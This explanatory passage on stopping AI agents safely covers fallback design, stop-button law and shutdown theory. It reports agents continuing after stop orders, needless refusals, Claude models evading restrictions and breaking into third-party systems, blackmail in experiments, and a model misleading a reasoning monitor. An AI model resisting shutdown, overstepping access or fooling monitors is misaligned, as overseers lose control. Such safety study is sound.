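| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Perez asked whether anything could have stopped the system in the cases where nothing did. In 340 cases, somebody had a means of stopping it but didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. For agents, technology was missing more often than authority, in 30 cases compared with 5.

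The two models' answers matched in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements partly by his own judgment and partly by rules fixed in advance, which mostly selected the answer that weakened his argument. He also reviewed 24 deliberately difficult cases where the models' answers had matched, and changed the answer in five.

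The finding about legal authority depends heavily on a rule that required coders to classify harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Perez acknowledges that a reader could reasonably classify many of these cases as technical.

The 80% is also hard to interpret. People rarely report a harm that someone prevented, so the database contains too few successful stops. The distinction between a stop and a late reaction is also unclear. Uber's suspension of its test programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian counts as a stop, but a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots, days after one hit a child, does not.

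The study has even less information on software agents. Perez's definition of an agent includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and only 6 of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. The categories also record what stopped a system but not the state it was left in.

### "A halt in a safe state"

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must build this in, and the company using the system assigns the people who oversee it.

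The Act does not define a safe state or explain how to reach one. Perez adds that it doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. No public authority has power over the stop button. For Knight's program, a safe state could mean that no more orders go out, or that the firm no longer holds unwanted positions. Pressing the button while the migrating agent is between the fourth and fifth servers would halt the program but hardly leave things in a safe state. Many such agents would probably fall outside the rule, since it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

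The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems built into regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed both dates. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first.

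One of those standards may fill part of the gap. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European draft on human oversight in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft was open for comment until October and has a clause on "safe state transition", separate from its clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing a system.

### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies that govern AI, and found binding stopping requirements in seven.

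| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A built-in stop for high-risk systems; users must suspend a system they have reason to think poses a risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Companies must carry out an emergency shutdown if an agency requests it to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless they have good cause not to |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Companies must end a violation of their safety duties if the minister orders it |
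| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident; agencies can also require suspension |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content; regulators can suspend a service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service after finding a major security threat |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables required labelling |

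Only the EU Act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a running system. California's rule is about labels, and the system keeps running for every other customer.

The proportion depends on how one counts similar laws. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots with broadly similar duties, and none requires a stop. Counting them as one entry reduces the total to 28, and the seven that require a stop are then a quarter of it. Perez also left out laws, such as vehicle codes, on activities that existed before AI, so the survey does not cover most of the rules under which automated cars must stop.

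His criticism of what the seven contain doesn't depend on the count. None of them covers the servers an agent runs on, the processors or the power supply, and none specifies the order in which to stop the parts of a system. Only China's 2026 measures require a provider that stops a service to keep the relevant records.

Two American bills address the aftermath more directly. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use or shut the system down. They would also have to preserve the model and its operating data when a stop is ordered. Neither bill sets an order for these steps.

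## Choosing a fallback for agents that cannot simply stop

An aircraft's crew know before take-off where they can land if an engine fails. A software agent migrating a customer database has no such plan unless someone writes one before the agent switches the first server. Practice in driving and aviation suggests what the plan should contain.

### Six design rules

The middle column of the table reports existing practice. The right-hand column is this reference's inference from it.

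| Rule | Practice on the road or in the air | Inference for software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first whether inaction is safe | Koopman and Wagner separate lifts and trains, which can shut down, from aircraft, which cannot | Ask again at every stage, because the answer can change within minutes |
| Name the commit points | V1 on the runway; EASA's take-off decision point | Mark the steps between which a halt does more harm than going on |
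| Prepare the fallback before starting | EASA's diversion sites; the emergency path that Safe Halt always has ready | Write and rehearse the steps that end the task before the agent begins it |
| Reserve what the fallback needs | Battery energy kept for the landing | Set aside time, access and budget that the agent cannot spend |
| Let a simpler, independent system carry it out | Run-time assurance | Give the job to a small program with its own access |
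| Set conditions for resuming | ISO's rule that a person must be involved before a stopped car drives on | Have a named person check what changed during the halt |

The first rule often makes the others unnecessary. If an agent is drafting a report that nobody needs today, the best fallback is to end the program.

To work out the reserve for the migration, suppose switching a server to the new database takes two minutes and switching it back takes three, because a program must also copy recent changes back.

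| Servers already switched | Time to finish | Time to reverse | Quicker way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 min | 3 min | Reverse |
| 4 | 12 min | 12 min | Equal |
| 7 | 6 min | 21 min | Finish |
| 9 | 2 min | 27 min | Finish |

The fallback takes up to 12 minutes from whenever the stop comes. If the stop comes after four servers, eight minutes into the switch, the fallback runs until minute 20. It could not finish if the access key expired at minute 15, so the agent should not start the switch with such a key, just as an aircraft should not take off without enough energy to land.

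It's better still to remove the commit point. With the single shared setting described earlier, the agent needs no such reserve.

Laws and standards for AI contain little guidance on resuming, but Perez describes one orderly restart. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw two of them from all users. Access returned in stages after Anthropic had trained a filter against the weakness the government had pointed to. Resuming therefore depended on evidence about the original cause. An agent halted halfway through a task also needs a check of its surroundings, which may have changed while it was off.

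### Handing over a cooling plant

Google's data centres had an early example of an AI controller with a working fallback. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Chris Gamble and Jim Gao describe how Google and the AI company DeepMind gave it direct control of cooling. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the one that would use the least energy within a set of safety limits.

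The AI ran in the cloud. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. The data centre's control system checked the remaining actions again before carrying them out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the system would switch it off automatically if the AI broke a safety limit. Control then returned smoothly to the rules used to run the plant before.

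A data centre's cooling can't simply stop while the servers are running. In a hall with 3,000 cubic metres of air, the air weighs about 3,600 kg and takes about 3.6 megajoules to warm by 1 °C. Servers that draw 1 megawatt give off 1 megajoule of heat a second, so if the air absorbed all of it, the hall would warm by 10 °C in about 36 seconds. Walls, equipment and chilled water slow this down, but operators may still have only minutes to respond.

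"Switching off the AI" could therefore mean three very different things.

| What the operator does | Effect on cooling | When trouble starts |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down the AI and the equipment it controls | Stops | Within minutes |
| Shuts down the AI and keeps its last settings | Continues unchanged | When the weather or the computing load changes |
| Hands control to the local rules | Continues and adjusts, but uses more energy | When the local controls or the equipment fail |

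Keeping the last settings works only while conditions stay the same, just as a car that holds its last course after its computer freezes stays on the road only until the road bends.

Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30%. At that rate, cooling that uses 100 units of energy under the local rules would use 70 under the AI, so a false alarm wastes 30 units while it lasts but endangers nobody. Operators can therefore switch to the local rules at the first sign of trouble, whereas an airline crew has to be much surer before rejecting a take-off at high speed.

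The post doesn't report how often the system handed over control or how well the transfers went, so it is evidence that engineers can build such a fallback, but not that it is reliable. The two controllers also shared sensors and cooling equipment, so a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings.

Later projects applied the approach to other buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reported savings of 14 to 21% in a working data centre, with no breach of the safety limits in about 2,000 hours of trials.

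Cooling was an easy case in one respect, because engineers already had a simple controller that worked. Most software agents replace a person rather than a simpler controller. The invoice agent's fallback is the clerk who used to pay the suppliers, and the clerk can take over only if they are still employed, still practised at the work and able to log in.

### Is inaction a sound baseline?

Researchers who try to limit an agent's side effects have run into the same problem. One approach, called an impact measure, subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

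*adjusted reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)*

Here *d* measures how much the actual state differs from a baseline, or how much worse it is, and *β* sets how heavily this counts. An obvious baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that suddenly ceasing to act may itself have significant effects, for example if a robot is carrying a heavy box. They suggested replacing inaction with a policy known to be safe, even if it performs less well. The local rules in Google's data centre were such a policy.

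Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared several baselines in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back, because without the agent the vase would have broken. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and they penalise only the loss of options relative to doing nothing.

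This baseline avoids the vase problem, but it works badly for an agent that has switched four of ten servers, because doing nothing from that point would put thousands of customer changes in conflict within an hour. If the agent finishes carelessly and loses 1,000 changes, it may incur no penalty, since the result looks better than inaction. Comparing the result with a tested procedure that loses no changes would show the failure. For work that cannot simply stop, the prepared fallback is therefore a better baseline than inaction.

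### The case for stopping at once

None of this shows that an agent should be allowed to finish, because an immediate stop has large advantages. One is that engineers can test it easily, by pressing the button and checking that the agent no longer acts. A wind-down has to work from every stage of the task. The migration has eleven stages, from no servers switched to all ten, so testing each stage with five different faults would take 55 cases.

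An immediate stop also requires no judgement from the agent. If the agent is allowed to finish safely, it decides what is safe, even though its conduct may be the reason for the stop. An agent that is trying to keep running, or an intruder who controls it, can also exploit an exemption. For example, if nobody may halt the agent during a switch, either can make sure that a switch is always under way.

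Suppose that halting mid-switch does 100 units of harm, that a compromised agent does 50 units a minute, and that finishing takes 12 minutes. Letting the agent finish would then do 600 units of harm if it is compromised and, in this simple model, none if it is sound. Letting it finish is therefore better than halting it only if the chance that it is compromised is below one in six. People usually press a stop button because something looks wrong, so the chance at that moment could easily be higher.

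The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a more general reason for concern in *The Shutdown Problem* (2025). He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents whose preferences meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give up something they value. More patient agents will give up more to influence it.

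A simple calculation, separate from Thornley's proof, shows why patience matters. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit for every step it keeps running and values each later step at a fraction *γ* of the one before. Running indefinitely is then worth 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 units when *γ* = 0.9 and 100 when *γ* = 0.99, so the more patient agent would give up ten times as much to avoid shutdown. It is unclear whether today's agents have preferences stable enough for the theorems to apply.

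For many tasks, an immediate stop is the right fallback because it harms nobody. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors models during tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Stopping immediately is appropriate here because hardly anything outside the test depends on it being finished.

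Even a simple stop button works only if someone presses it. Perez recounts that for more than twenty minutes, riders passed a man caught in a Massachusetts escalator without pressing the marked button beside them.

### How agents respond to a stop

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios, 67 of them about interruption. In those 67, the agent is operating a system such as a warehouse transport system, an irrigation network or a medication dispenser when it receives a clear order to stop. Another AI model, playing a user, then presses the agent to continue, for instance by pointing out that the work is nearly complete or suggesting that it clear the queue first. The simulated user may not pretend that anyone has withdrawn the order.

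Each episode lasts up to four turns. The agent passes if it only observes, pauses, cancels, saves its progress, reports, or asks for permission to resume. It fails if it continues the work, even if it has acknowledged the order. Every agent faced each scenario twice, once with a prompt that included a statement that it was trusted to act independently and once with a prompt that included a warning about its limits.

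With Meta's Llama-4-Maverick as the judge, the agents failed 12.3% of the interruption episodes on average. Excluding one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, lowers the average to about 5%. The table also shows how often an agent refused or stopped when it could have made progress safely, measured on a sample covering all kinds of scenario.

| Agent | Continued after an order to stop | Refused or stopped needlessly |
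|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 24.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 25.9% |

Among these seven agents, the ones that best obey instructions to stop also tend to stop unnecessarily. This is a nuisance in most office work, but it could be dangerous where doing nothing can cause harm.

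The exact percentages depend on the judge. In a related category, about agents that respond slowly or incompletely to corrections, Llama-4-Maverick as judge recorded failures in 84.7% of episodes, while the study's main judge, GPT-5.4, placed the category among the lower-risk ones. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 80% of a sample of episodes. Such disagreements could explain the gap between 2% and 8%, but not the one between 91% and zero.

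The scenarios also assume that pausing is always right. They measure whether an agent obeys, so an agent would still pass if it paused halfway through an operation that is dangerous to interrupt.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when nobody has told them to. In 55 of its 496 tasks, there is no attacker, only a user making an ordinary request that is vague, urgent or hard to undo. The agent has real tools on an isolated computer. A safe agent looks at the situation before acting, narrows the task, asks a question, or refuses a destructive shortcut.

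Across twelve models, an average of 41% of tasks ended in unsafe outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 11 of 55 tasks (20.0%), and GLM-4.7-Flash the highest, at 34 (61.8%). Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge, which may have favoured it. With only 55 tasks, the margin of error on its score is about 11 percentage points either way.

Li and colleagues chose these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't describe everyday use, and developers have since released newer models. But an agent permitted to finish safely would need the judgement that these tasks test. It would have to recognise which steps are irreversible and which shortcuts are harmful, and even the best model failed one time in five on these tasks.

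Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups cases from the company's own tests and internal work into four kinds: Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around restrictions on data, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than earlier security incidents.

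According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Anthropic then cut off web access in all its internal tests. This immediate, external stop didn't rely on Claude's cooperation, but it could not take back what Claude had already sent, including an invented tip to the police.

The earlier incidents are more informative about agents that try to stop by themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models had instructions to attack a fictional target and had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

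An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. In another case, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack. An agent should therefore always have a way to give up, but operators shouldn't rely on the agent to use it.

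### Stopping the agent without abandoning the work

Defenders of a wind-down can reply that it should be short, fixed in advance and run by something other than the agent. The systems the agent uses would reject its keys at once, and a small program with its own keys would finish or reverse the switch between databases. In the sequenced shutdown described earlier, by contrast, the agent's keys had to stay valid until the switch was over.

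This fits a standard account of interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong define an interruption as temporarily replacing an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with another one. The new policy might shut a robot down or steer it out of a delicate situation.

Orseau and Armstrong studied what an agent learns from interruptions. In their example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot loses reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors even on dry days. A safely interruptible agent learns as if the interruptions would not happen again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a common method of learning from trial and error, has this property under certain conditions, and that a similar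 method, Sarsa, has it after a small change.

Their result removes one reason for an agent to resist being stopped. An agent that reasons about its situation might still interfere with the shutdown button, which is the case that worries Thornley. Each part of the reply therefore has to work even if the agent would rather continue.

A time limit reduces what an agent can gain from running its own wind-down. For the patient agent with *γ* = 0.99, twelve more steps are worth about 11 units, compared with 100 for running indefinitely. A limit also leaves less time for errors. When Jia and colleagues raised the maximum length of 180 scenarios from four turns to ten, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43% to 49%. But even a short wind-down rewards an agent for being in the middle of a task. That reward disappears only if the agent has no part in the wind-down, and even then an agent that cares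 about the result may prefer to see the work finished.

Someone other than the agent has to check the shutdown plan before the task starts, because a compromised agent can hide a harmful step in a plan it writes itself. The program that carries out the plan should accept only a few kinds of step, such as "switch this server back". It must also determine how much of the work is done, using the records of the databases and tools, because the agent's own notes may be wrong or deliberately false.

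A separate program can run the fallback, but this helps only if the agent cannot mislead it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and this reasoning misled the monitor too. An aircraft backup that relies on the same faulty sensor as the main controller has a similar weakness. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably. For interruptions, Jia and colleagues recommend a simpler mechanism, a latch that disables every tool the agent could use to continue and that the agent cannot release.

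In the earlier calculation, if the separate program fails one time in twenty and each failure is as bad as a plain halt, the expected harm is 5 units, compared with 100 for halting everything at once. If the program has not finished by its deadline, it also stops and calls a person. It holds powerful keys and could itself become a target, which is another reason to restrict it to a few steps.

The reply therefore seems sound for work that companies do repeatedly, such as payments, migrations and cooling, because they can afford to build and rehearse the second program. It is much weaker for a one-off task that a user describes in a sentence, because nobody will have written a wind-down for it, and an agent that improvises one is again judging its own actions. In such tasks, the agent should stop at once if inaction is harmless or does only damage that people can repair. It should not start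 a task where inaction would be dangerous unless a person is ready to take over.

### Where the aircraft analogy fails

Unlike an engine, which doesn't fail more often because it has a backup, an agent might behave differently because of how its fallback works. For example, it might act between a monitor's checks or make itself disruptive to halt. In a post on agentic misalignment, Anthropic describes earlier experiments in which leading models took harmful actions, including blackmail, in invented scenarios. The company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

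Its review of the four security incidents found recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in favour of carrying on, but no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Designers still have to allow for strategic resistance, although these incidents are not examples of it. If an agent works against its monitor, their failures are not independent, so the usual redundancy calculations no longer hold.

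The failure rates are also unknown. The cooling trial had no safety breaches in 2,000 hours, which is a good result, but it can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 1.5 breaches per thousand hours. That rate is more than a million times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an air taxi. General-purpose agents are harder to measure because their tasks vary so much and the software around a model also matters. Li and colleagues ran the same attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three agent frameworks, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and the model's overall security score ranged from 43.8 to 59.0 out of 100.

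Even counting past failures is difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million records found all four and no others of similar severity. Anthropic also acknowledges that it did not foresee misbehaviour this serious from its pre-release tests. It has since simulated one exercise, and in the simulation Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how well these rates apply to real systems.

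Pilots and engineers can also use a model of flight to calculate how far an aircraft will glide or how early its backup must brake. No comparable equations describe what happens in a company's accounts, databases and contracts when an agent halts.

An aircraft's momentum makes it hard to stop, but also limits how much can change between a monitor's checks. A software agent with access to a bank account can be harmless at one check and make a ruinous payment before the next, however short the interval.

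Designers can impose a limit where physics does not provide one. If the bank caps the agent's payments at €1,000 a minute, a monitor checks every five minutes, and cancelling the agent's access takes two more minutes, a malfunction can cost at most €7,000. The bank has to enforce the limit, since an agent could exceed one that exists only in its instructions. The method works only for harm that someone can count and cap, so a daily limit on emails does little good if the first email contains the customer database.
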